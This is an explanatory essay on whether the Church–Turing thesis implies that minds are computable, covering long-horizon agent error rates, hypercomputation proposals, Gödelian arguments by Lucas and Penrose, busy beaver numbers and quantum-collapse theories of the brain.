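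In a simplified calculation, if each answer is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong about once in 100 million moves. Voting then raises the chance of completing the whole puzzle from practically zero to about 99%. However, the researchers supplied the strategy, and the puzzle divides neatly into single moves. In most real work, part of the difficulty is deciding what the steps are.

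### Long tasks in late 2026

Errors in real work are rarely independent. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, stays in an agent's working files and distorts everything built on them. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, while agents that looked ahead recovered consistently.

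*Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured ten models on tasks of four lengths. Their average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. One Qwen model succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. The simple formula predicts that it would succeed on 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. Three of the strongest models still succeeded at least 79% of the time on very long tasks. The formula can therefore overestimate the success of a model that persists in its errors and underestimate that of a model that recovers.

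Software projects now provide much larger examples. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes porting Bun, a set of JavaScript tools with about 535,000 lines of code, from the language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Without corrections, Claude would have needed an error rate below one line in 770,000 to have even a 50% chance of a flawless result. Programming doesn't require that accuracy, because compilers and tests expose many mistakes, which an agent can then fix. A port is also a favourable case, since the old program already defines what the new one should do.

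The surrounding system can also change how well the same model does on unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of new interactive environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The perfect score therefore reflects both the model and its setup, and the model's theoretical expressive power cannot explain the gap of almost 30 points.

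## What the Church–Turing thesis implies about minds and brains

An agent that can imitate any Turing machine could in principle reproduce human thinking, provided that human thinking is computable. Many writers believe that the Church–Turing thesis guarantees this. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, for example, gives the thesis a "positive side": if humans can solve a problem or do something intelligent, people can eventually build machines that do the same. The usual inference has three steps:

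1. By the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any computation.
2. The brain is a mechanism, and whatever a mechanism does is a computation.
3. A Turing machine can therefore do whatever the brain does.

The word "computation" changes meaning between the first two steps. The Church–Turing thesis is about calculations a person could do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. In the step about the brain, "computation" means anything that any mechanism does, and the thesis does not cover that.

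### Rule-following people and machines in general

Turing proved that a universal machine can simulate any Turing machine. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it a myth that Turing proved it can simulate any machine. Copeland distinguishes the Church–Turing thesis from a much stronger "maximality thesis", that every function a machine can generate from a finite program is computable. He also distinguishes it from a "simulation thesis", that a Turing machine can simulate any process with a mathematical description.

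Paul and Patricia Churchland overlooked these distinctions in 1990, when they wrote that a computer with the right program and enough memory and time "can compute any rule-governed input-output function". The halting function has an exact rule, 1 for each program that halts and 0 for each that doesn't, but no Turing machine computes it. Most functions are uncomputable, because there are infinitely more functions than programs.

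The maximality thesis isn't a truth of logic either. If a Turing machine took a minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, it would complete infinitely many steps within two minutes. To find out whether a program halts, the machine would write 0 in a reserved cell and simulate the program, changing the 0 to 1 if the program halted. After two minutes the cell would hold the right answer, although every step was an ordinary one. Nobody can build this machine, but the obstacle is physical rather than logical.

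The psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell thought that mathematicians had settled what machines can compute, because so many different definitions of computing yield the same class of functions. But those definitions all aimed to capture what a person can calculate by rule, so their agreement is excellent evidence for the Church–Turing thesis but not evidence about machines in general.

### Three arguments from the thesis to computationalism

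Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, accepts that if the brain computes in the ordinary sense of the word, the thesis implies that some Turing machine computes the same functions. But computationalism, the view that computations in the brain explain mental capacities, could still be false in two ways. The brain might compute something that no Turing machine can, which philosophers call hypercomputation. Or it might produce thought without computing, just as a stomach digests food without computing. Piccinini examines three attempts to rule out both possibilities without evidence from neuroscience.

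One attempt relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which has a modest and a bold version. In the modest version, a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical device can compute. Piccinini finds this plausible, but it leaves open whether the brain is a computing device. The bold version extends the claim to everything that physical systems do, whether or not they compute. True randomness would refute it. Suppose we recorded forever, second by second, whether a radioactive sample emitted a particle. There are infinitely more possible records than programs, so the probability that any program prints this one is zero. Even if the bold version were true, it would apply to stomachs as much as to brains, so it could not explain what is special about minds.

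The philosopher Judson Webb argued in 1980 that people have finitely many internal states, can distinguish finitely many situations, and build all their behaviour from finitely many basic actions. A finite table could then describe a person, as it describes a Turing machine. Webb took the first two assumptions from Turing, but Turing made them only about someone who is calculating and must not confuse one state of mind with another. They don't carry over to someone catching a ball. Neuroscientists' equations let a neuron's voltage vary continuously, which gives the neuron infinitely many possible states. Noise probably limits the brain to finitely many states that it can reliably tell apart, but the evidence for that comes from physics and biology, not from Turing's analysis of calculation.

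In 1978, Daniel Dennett argued that a psychological theory explains nothing if it explains intelligence by a smaller intelligence inside the head. The simplest parts in the theory must therefore do jobs that need no intelligence, jobs that "any fool can do". Dennett took these jobs to be effective procedures, which a Turing machine can carry out according to the Church–Turing thesis. Piccinini agrees that the simplest parts must need no intelligence but denies that they must follow procedures. A heart valve, for example, works without intelligence or instructions. Dennett could reply that a Turing machine can imitate anything so simple, but that would be a claim about physics that the Church–Turing thesis doesn't support.

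### Simulating a brain and explaining it

A perfect simulation of a brain would not show that the brain itself computes. Meteorologists simulate storms on computers, but nobody concludes from this that storms compute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) explains, such a model uses equations to calculate an approximate description of the storm.

We also can't conclude that a system computes just because we can match its states to the steps of a computation. The encyclopedia article gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. Its temperature passes through four successive values. If we label them 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to behave like a NOT gate, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, with its output fed back in. But a real gate turns 0 into 1 whenever it receives a 0, while the rock would cool down if it were brought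 to the same starting temperature in the evening. On most accounts of computation, the rule must also hold in cases that didn't happen.

A simulation that behaves as people do would be enough to show that human intelligence is computable, but the Turing machine is the right model of intelligence only if computation explains how people think. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope*, accept that no program computes more than a Turing machine, but deny that this makes all programs equivalent for the study of the mind. They compare computable functions to bricks. Any sound brick will do for building a house, but an architect learns little about houses from knowing this.

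If an ability consists in producing words, answers or decisions, a good enough simulation of thinking has that ability. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a simulated chess player's moves can win a real game. Simulated thinking differs in this way from a simulated storm, which produces no real rain.

How accurate a brain simulation must be depends on its purpose. Piccinini points out that chaotic systems magnify small errors, so any simulation of one soon departs from the original. A simulated brain would therefore poorly predict what a particular person will say next week. But an AGI only has to respond as a capable person might have, and a random-number generator can stand in for chance events in the brain.

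### Support for the physical thesis

Philosophers have tightened the modest physical thesis by specifying what counts as computing. The user must be able to choose the input, read the output without error, say in advance which function the device should compute, and repeat the process to check it. A radioactive sample fails these conditions because nobody can set it to answer a chosen question. Here is how the three theses compare:

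| Claim | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Church–Turing thesis | Whatever a person can calculate by fixed rules | Very well supported |
| Modest physical thesis | Whatever people can use a physical device to compute | No known exception |
| Bold physical thesis | Whatever any physical system does | False if nature contains true randomness |

In 1980 Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, gave an influential argument that a Turing machine can compute anything computable by a device that works in separate, deterministic steps. He assumed that the device's parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size and that signals cannot travel faster than light. In one step, each part can then respond only to its immediate neighbourhood, which has only finitely many possible arrangements. A finite list of rules therefore covers every case, and a Turing machine can apply those rules to one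 neighbourhood after another, even if the device updates all its parts at once. Gandy's argument extends Turing's from a person calculating alone to machines that work in parallel. It does not cover devices that are continuous or random, and the brain may be both.

Deutsch's argument that AGI is possible rests on a broader principle he proposed in 1985: a universal computer that works by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that takes finite resources to realise. He argued that classical physics breaks this principle because its quantities vary continuously. He showed that quantum theory is compatible with it if the computer is a quantum computer, though this doesn't prove that nature obeys the principle. Quantum computers are faster than Turing machines at some tasks, but they compute the same functions. Copeland writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that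 Deutsch's principle is a completely different claim from Turing's, not a more exact version of it.

Practical experience also supports the modest thesis. Every computing device built so far computes only computable functions, and scientists routinely use computers to approximate the equations of physics. But in 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an odd case in which the standard wave equation turns a computable starting state into an uncomputable result. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong later showed that the effect disappears under more realistic assumptions about how physicists describe and measure waves.

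If the modest thesis is true, the brain isn't a hypercomputer. Anyone who thinks brains can reliably solve problems that no Turing machine can solve therefore needs an exception to the thesis, and theorists have proposed several.

### Networks with infinitely precise weights

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied neural networks whose signals take continuous values. What these networks can compute depends on the numbers allowed as weights.

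| Weights | Computing power |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | A finite automaton |
| Fractions | A Turing machine |
| Any real numbers | Any function on strings of bits, given enough time |

The extra power in the last row comes from the digits of the weights. If all programs are numbered, there is a number *r* between 0 and 1 whose *n*-th binary digit is 1 if program *n* halts and 0 if it doesn't. A network with *r* as a weight can extract these digits in order by repeatedly doubling *r*. The whole part after each doubling is the next digit, and the network removes it before doubling again. If *r* started 0.0110, for example, the first doubling would give 0.110, so the first digit is 0, and the second would give 1.10, so the second digit is 1. The network can determine whether program 1,000 halts by extracting the thousandth digit.

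Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, presents such networks as a natural model of neural computing, and UMass Amherst's *Super-Turing Computation* states that the model can solve the halting problem. This is mathematically correct, but building the network would require setting a weight exactly. An error of one part in a million corrupts every binary digit after about the twentieth, and reading a hundred digits requires an accuracy of about one part in 10³⁰. Nobody knows how to find the right digits either, since no program can compute them.

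Noise removes the extra power. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that any noise in the signals, however small, reduces these networks to finite automata if their answers must be reliable. Maass and Sontag then showed that with common bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, the networks cannot even do everything finite automata can. Real neurons are noisy, so these results are strong evidence against the idea that human abilities come from infinite precision.

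### A computer in orbit around a black hole

A quite different proposal uses an ordinary computer but relies on general relativity, in which time passes at different rates for observers on different paths. In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi describe a computer that orbits a rotating black hole forever while its user falls in. The user crosses the outer horizon, avoids the ring-shaped singularity and reaches a second, inner horizon. This takes a finite, possibly short, time by the user's own clock, but signals from any moment of the computer's endless future can reach the user by then.

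Suppose the user wants to know whether a program halts. The orbiting computer runs the program and sends a signal if it halts. If no signal has arrived by the time the user reaches the inner horizon, the user can conclude that the program never halts, because the computer has had infinite time to report. Etesi and Németi use the same method to test whether the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. The computer derives every theorem in turn and sends a signal if it finds a contradiction. The method doesn't work with the simplest kind of black hole, which has neither rotation nor electric charge, because the user would hit the singularity before late signals could arrive.

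Etesi and Németi claim only that classical general relativity permits this, not that it is possible given everything known about the universe. The computer needs unlimited memory and must run for ever, but a real machine would almost certainly break down eventually. The later the computer sends a signal, the higher the signal's frequency when it reaches the user, with no upper limit. False signals might also reach the user at the inner horizon, beyond which general relativity no longer predicts what happens. Etesi and Németi propose coding the signals to deal with false ones, but this would not prevent the computer from breaking down.

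Etesi and Németi list the claim that human brains compute only computable functions as a separate thesis, and they don't try to refute it. Piccinini observes that there is little reason to think neurons use exotic resources such as rotating black holes.

### Davis's reply

Martin Davis, the American logician who formulated the modern halting problem, became the best-known critic of hypercomputation, according to *Practical Intractability* (2012). His main objection is that such devices output only the uncomputable information that someone has put in. *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (Davis, 2006) argues that an uncomputable property has to be available beforehand to program the device. This objection is right about Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, because the weight *r* already contains every answer to the halting problem and the network only reads them out.

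This complaint doesn't apply to the black-hole computer, which starts with an ordinary finite program and gets its extra power from infinite running time. Objections to it have to be physical. In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, Davis (2004) quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's distinction between mathematical models that exceed Turing machines, which are a respectable subject, and the question of whether nature permits such devices, which is open.

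Davis's other point, which applies to both proposals, is that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one. If a mysterious box gave correct answers about a million programs, a Turing machine with a table of a million entries would have given the same answers. We could believe the box was a hypercomputer only if a well-tested physical theory explained how it worked.

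A human life also contains finitely many remarks and actions, so some finite table reproduces them all, much as Block's table reproduces a conversation. No record of human behaviour could therefore show that human thinking is uncomputable. Whether it is uncomputable is a meaningful question only if we are asking about the rules by which the brain works and how it would respond in situations that never arise.

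### An argument that physics is not algorithmic

If physics were uncomputable, the brain might be too. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) uses theorems in logic to argue that physics is uncomputable. The paper assumes that a complete theory of quantum gravity is a consistent set of axioms, with rules for deriving results, that can express arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem then implies that some true statements in the theory's language cannot be proved from its axioms. Related theorems by Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin imply that the theory cannot define its own truth or settle statements beyond a certain complexity. The paper concludes that a full theory needs "non-algorithmic understanding" and that the universe cannot be a computer simulation.

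Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that limits on what a theory can prove are not limits on what a process can do. The Game of Life, for example, is Turing-complete, so no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, and every consistent set of axioms for the game leaves some such facts unproved. Yet a laptop can run the game, because computing the next grid doesn't require answering those questions. If the argument of Faizal and colleagues were valid, it would show that a computer cannot simulate the Game of Life.

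Faizal and colleagues also point to undecidable problems within physics. For example, no algorithm can decide for every possible material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. The result applies to idealised, infinitely large materials. For any finite piece, a computer can in principle calculate the energy levels as accurately as we like. Here too, the result rules out a general method of prediction, but a material doesn't need to solve the general problem to behave as it does.

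Showing that nature is uncomputable would require finding a process whose next state depends on the answer to an undecidable question. Faizal and colleagues instead add a "truth predicate" to their theory, a source of truths that no algorithm can list, and suggest that nature realises this predicate as it realises the geometry of general relativity. This assumes that nature is uncomputable, which is what they set out to prove. They also rely on the Lucas–Penrose argument that human mathematicians can see truths no formal system can prove, so their work cannot independently support the claim that the mind is uncomputable.

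Other responses disagree about whether the proposal is physics. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, welcomes it and urges treating non-algorithmic understanding as part of nature, with human consciousness as a local expression of it. Smith and Stocks (2026), in *The Meta-Theory of Everything*, object that anyone who takes this step is no longer doing physics but something closer to theology or poetry. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) points out that when a theory cannot prove a given true statement, physicists can always move to a stronger theory that does. The stronger theory will have its own unprovable statements, but no particular fact about the world is beyond every theory.

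### The evidence that brains are computable

The Church–Turing thesis does not guarantee that the brain is computable, so this remains an empirical hypothesis. The best support for it is that neurons are noisy, which limits the precision a simulation needs. If random fluctuations blur a neuron's voltage by a thousandth of its range, only about ten binary digits of the voltage can carry information from one moment to the next, and a simulation that keeps thirty digits is already much more precise than the brain. Chaos may amplify fluctuations in later digits until they change what a person does, but those fluctuations are random. The simulated person would sometimes choose differently from the original, as the original might if the same situation could be repeated exactly.

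Scientists also know of no process in neurons that requires an uncomputable function to describe it, and they run models of neurons and neural circuits on ordinary computers. More direct evidence is that computers now play chess, translate and do arithmetic, all of which once required a human brain.

Davis wrote in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* that there is every reason to believe brains execute algorithms. Whether they do anything else "remains unknown", he added, although the simplest hypothesis is that they don't. This is a fair assessment of the evidence, which is still indirect. Nobody has simulated a whole human brain and compared the simulation's behaviour with a person's, and physicists have no complete theory from which to derive what brains can do. Neuroscientists would have strong evidence against the hypothesis if they found a repeatable brain process that survives noise and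 that only an uncomputable function describes.

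## Arguments from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines

Some philosophers and mathematicians believe that logic alone can show that the mind is not a computer. They start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which implies that no formal system of a certain kind can prove every truth of arithmetic. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that, for any given machine, people can recognise a truth that the machine cannot prove. The physicist Roger Penrose has defended related arguments since 1989. If these arguments are right, human intelligence is not computable and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains, no computer could have all of a person's cognitive abilities.

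### How Gödel built an unprovable sentence

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, all stated precisely enough that a program can check any proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that for every consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence about whole numbers that F cannot prove.

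Gödel began by turning formulas into numbers. Suppose the symbols 0, = and 1 have the codes 1, 2 and 3. Using these codes as exponents of successive primes turns the formula 0 = 1 into 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and factorising that number recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in a similar way. Because checking a proof is mechanical, a formula of arithmetic can express the relation "*y* is the number of a proof in F of formula number *x*".

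The next step is to make a sentence refer to itself. Take a formula that contains a variable *x* and has the number *n*, and write *n* in place of *x*. Let diag(*n*) be the number of the resulting sentence. Now consider this formula:

U(*x*): no *y* is the number of a proof in F of formula number diag(*x*)

U(*x*) also has a number, *u*. Writing *u* in place of *x* gives a sentence, G, which states that formula number diag(*u*) has no proof in F. That formula is G itself, because diag(*u*) is the number of the sentence we get by writing *u* into U(*x*). So G is true exactly when F cannot prove it.

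Suppose F proved G. Some number would then encode the proof, and F could confirm this by calculation. F would therefore also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true. Showing that F cannot prove the negation of G either requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, as the logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995).

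This reasoning can be formalized in F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

We can also express F's consistency as a fact about a program. Suppose a program lists all of F's proofs and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. F is consistent exactly when this program never stops. Penrose calls a statement that a particular Turing machine computation never halts a "P-sentence".

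### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that models a human mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence G that this machine cannot produce as true.
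4. A person can see that G is true.
5. The machine therefore cannot do everything a mind can, and the same is true of every other machine.

Turing had already considered an argument like this in 1950. He called a person's success against one machine a "petty triumph", and pointed out that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas replies that beating them all at once is unnecessary. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, first names a machine, and Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence as an axiom, the new machine has a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever follows some finite rule, so it also has a Gödel sentence.

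This is hard to keep up systematically. After infinitely many additions, one can combine them all and start again. Logicians number these stages with "ordinals", which continue past the whole numbers. Feferman recounts Turing's 1939 result that adding consistency statements to Peano arithmetic in this way eventually yields every true P-sentence. But this requires choosing the right route through the ordinals, which no algorithm can do in general. Turing attributed this step to intuition, but nobody has shown that human intuition always gets it right.

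### Knowing that a system is consistent

Hilary Putnam objected to the premise that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the machine's system is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person also has to know that the system is consistent. People are fairly confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but they could hardly tell by inspection whether a program as complicated as a brain is. Experts can be wrong about even simple systems. Gottlob Frege built a foundation for mathematics on principles about sets that seemed obvious, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

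In a 1990 talk, later published as *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas answers that the mechanist has to guarantee that the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent machine is not a plausible model of a mind. Given that guarantee, a person can conclude that G is true.

But this guarantee gives the person information the machine doesn't have. If we added that information to the machine as an axiom, it could prove G in one step. Lucas would say this makes it a different machine. By the same standard, a person who accepts the mechanist's word is no longer quite the person the machine was supposed to match.

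Mechanists also claim only that some machine matches the mind, so they don't have to name it. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Lucas's argument shows at most that if Lucas is a Turing machine, he cannot find out which one. Lucas calls mechanism vacuous unless mechanists specify the machine. But people can have good evidence that something exists before they can describe it. For example, biologists knew that inheritance had a physical basis long before anyone read a genome.

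The logician Judson Webb argued that if Lucas's method of defeating machines is exact, a machine can follow it too, and if it isn't, Lucas has no proof that it always works. Lucas accepts that he has no such proof, but says that a person who has "got the hang" of Gödel's argument can reasonably trust that it will work in new cases. That may be true, but it doesn't make the skill uncomputable, since neural networks also perform tasks for which nobody has written down the rules.

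### Machines that make mistakes

Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove. A machine that sometimes makes mistakes could, like a person, assert its own Gödel sentence without proof.

Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas objects that in standard logic an inconsistent system proves every sentence, whereas people don't assert everything and usually withdraw one of two claims when they notice that the two conflict. He regards human inconsistencies as occasional malfunctions and argues that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

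A machine could assert some sentences tentatively and withdraw any that lead to trouble. Its settled beliefs would be those it asserts at some point and never withdraws. In general, no program can list them, because a sentence that has survived so far may still be withdrawn later. Gödel's original theorem covers only systems whose theorems a program can list, so it doesn't apply directly to these beliefs. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends the theorem to such cases, so correcting mistakes does not remove incompleteness. But to show that they can outdo this machine, a person would have to know that everything it will ever settle on is consistent, which is even harder than checking the consistency of a fixed set of axioms.

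Lucas discusses a machine of roughly this type, which adds unproved statements to its axioms and drops them if they lead to contradictions. He objects that it might accept the negation of its Gödel sentence, which is false but would never lead to a contradiction. Feferman gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, this system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. But human mathematicians could make the same mistake. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) similarly argues that choosing assumptions is a fallible part of mathematics and that Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a machine from doing it.

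### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose tried to avoid these objections in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His first conclusion is that human mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm they can know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), accepts this conclusion but thinks it doesn't threaten AI, because people could be using a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. Penrose considers this implausible, because we could look at the algorithm's axioms and rules one by one and see that each is valid. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain would not come as a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any program that accepts or rejects statements into such a list, but some of the rules may be as complicated as the original program.

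Penrose's second argument supposes that we know, or at least assume, which system we are:

1. Suppose that F contains every method of mathematical proof available to people, or "I am F" for short.
2. I trust these methods, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". By supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
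5. But I have just shown that it is true, using only my own methods and the assumption "I am F", which is all that F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers considers this argument much better than earlier versions, because it doesn't require anyone to see that F is sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he argues that the flaw is the assumption that we know we are sound. Suppose a reasoner is certain that its beliefs are consistent, and let K be the sentence "I do not believe K". If the reasoner believed K, it would also believe that it believed K, and these two beliefs would conflict. Since it is certain that its beliefs don't conflict, it concludes that it does not believe K. But that conclusion is K, so it does believe K, and its beliefs conflict. This contradiction arises whether or not the reasoner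 is a computer.

Penrose (1996) answers that his argument concerns only assertions of P-sentences, and K is not a P-sentence. He describes an imaginary reasoner that asserts all the true P-sentences and no false ones. This reasoner can trust its own assertions without contradiction, though no Turing machine could assert exactly the same P-sentences.

The example shows that trusting oneself about a limited subject can be coherent. But Penrose's argument also relies on the statements "I am F" and "F′ is sound", which concern human methods of proof and are not P-sentences. The philosopher Peter Koellner analysed the argument using exact rules for truth and provability, and found that it fails. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, he thinks there are probably unresolvable problems even if human reasoning is sound.

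Feferman found several technical errors in Penrose's book. For example, Penrose claimed that a consistent system always stays consistent when we add its Gödel sentence. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is a counterexample, because the Gödel sentence of this system implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the added axiom. Feferman thought that these errors did not by themselves refute Penrose's case, and Penrose corrected the most significant one in later printings. Feferman considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he found that the Gödelian argument did not support that view.

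Penrose answers the objection about human error by arguing that mathematicians' mistakes are correctable, because there is an ideal standard of proof to measure them against. He asks how people could have access to an ideal beyond computation if they were only computers. But a program can work towards a goal it cannot fully reach. For example, no program can produce a complete list of the programs that never halt. A program can still prove that many of them never halt, and it can find more with better methods.

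*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) finds that most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by such arguments but disagree about what is wrong with them. Lucas took this disagreement as a sign that he was not entirely wrong. But an argument can have more than one weak premise, and the main objections are compatible. For instance, Putnam's criticism applies if the machine is consistent, and Turing's applies if it isn't.

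### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more careful than Lucas and Penrose about what his theorem implied. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or some arithmetic problems are absolutely unsolvable for the human mind. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he was convinced, as Lucas and Penrose were, that human thought is superior to machines, but he did not present this as proved.

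The argument for the disjunction starts with an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and proves only truths. If no machine can produce exactly the same theorems, the first alternative is true. If some machine can, its theorems form a sound formal system, and that system's Gödel sentence is true but unprovable in the system. The mathematician therefore can't prove the sentence, and can't disprove it either, because its negation is false. Deciding the sentence is then an absolutely unsolvable problem, so the second alternative is true.

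Koellner showed that if we state the assumptions about truth and knowledge exactly, we can prove Gödel's disjunction but cannot prove either alternative on its own. He drew on work by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson. Carlson proved in 2000 that an idealised mathematician could, without contradiction, be a machine and know that it is a machine, as long as it doesn't know which one.

This is close to what Benacerraf had concluded. Koellner's result also explains why Lucas's argument is tempting. If we could know both which machine we were and that it was sound, we could derive a contradiction.

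The disjunction is about an idealised mathematician. Actual people prove only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, so a finite table could match their output.

### The busy beaver

The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and several colleagues proposed a different argument in 2006. They used the busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. When Turing machines with *n* working states and two symbols, 0 and 1, start on a tape full of 0s, some run forever and others eventually stop. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any of the stopping machines takes.

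With two states, the longest-running machine that stops has these rules:

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | stop |

It stops after six steps and leaves four 1s on the tape, so BB(2) = 6. The next values grow quickly:

| States | BB(*n*) | Year of proof |
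|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 1965 |
| 4 | 107 | 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 2024 |

No Turing machine computes BB(*n*) for every *n*, because such a machine could be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether an *n*-state machine stops on a blank tape, we could run it for BB(*n*) steps, and if it had not stopped by then, it never would.

Bringsjord and colleagues argue that if people can determine BB(*n*), they can eventually determine BB(*n* + 1). People could then determine the function for every *n*, given enough time, which no Turing machine can do.

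The record so far doesn't support that premise. Any finite list of values is computable, since a program can store it. The value for five states also came from computation. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the longest-running machine in a computer search in 1989. There are about 17 trillion rule tables with five states, but many behave equivalently, and an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge reduced the problem to about 181 million machines. Its members wrote programs to recognise different kinds of endless behaviour and checked the result with the proof assistant Coq. People supplied the ideas for these programs, but a program that listed every proof from the standard axioms would eventually have found the same value.

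BB(6) is much harder to determine. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that stops only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Finding the value of BB(6) also requires settling whether a machine nicknamed Antihydra ever stops, a question that closely resembles the Collatz problem.

Gödel's theorem poses a deeper obstacle. Stefan O'Rear designed a machine with 748 states that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. If those axioms could prove the value of BB(748), they could also prove their own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem they can do only if they are inconsistent. People would need new axioms to determine this value, and more of them as *n* grew. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that people can always find the right ones, which is the point in dispute.

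### Quantum collapse in microtubules

Penrose concluded that something in the brain must be uncomputable, so he looked for a physical process that could be responsible. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states. When someone measures it, the superposition appears to collapse into one of them. Penrose proposes that gravity causes collapse even without a measurement, after a time of about

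τ ≈ ħ / E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is a gravitational energy that measures how much the superposed arrangements of mass differ. In standard quantum theory the outcome is random. Penrose conjectures that it instead follows an uncomputable rule, which a future theory of quantum gravity would describe.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help give cells their shape. In the theory that he and Penrose developed in the 1990s, proteins in the microtubules of many neurons enter a shared superposition, and each collapse produces a moment of conscious experience. When Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland criticised the proposal, Penrose and Hameroff replied that parts of the criticism were misleading or factually wrong.

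A superposition this large would typically have to last for tens of milliseconds. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that interactions with surrounding particles would destroy it, through a process called decoherence, in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is too short by a factor of more than 100 billion.

Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. After correcting for the differences, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still hundreds to thousands of times too short for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. They suggested that ordered water, a surrounding gel and energy from the cell's metabolism might protect the superposition for longer.

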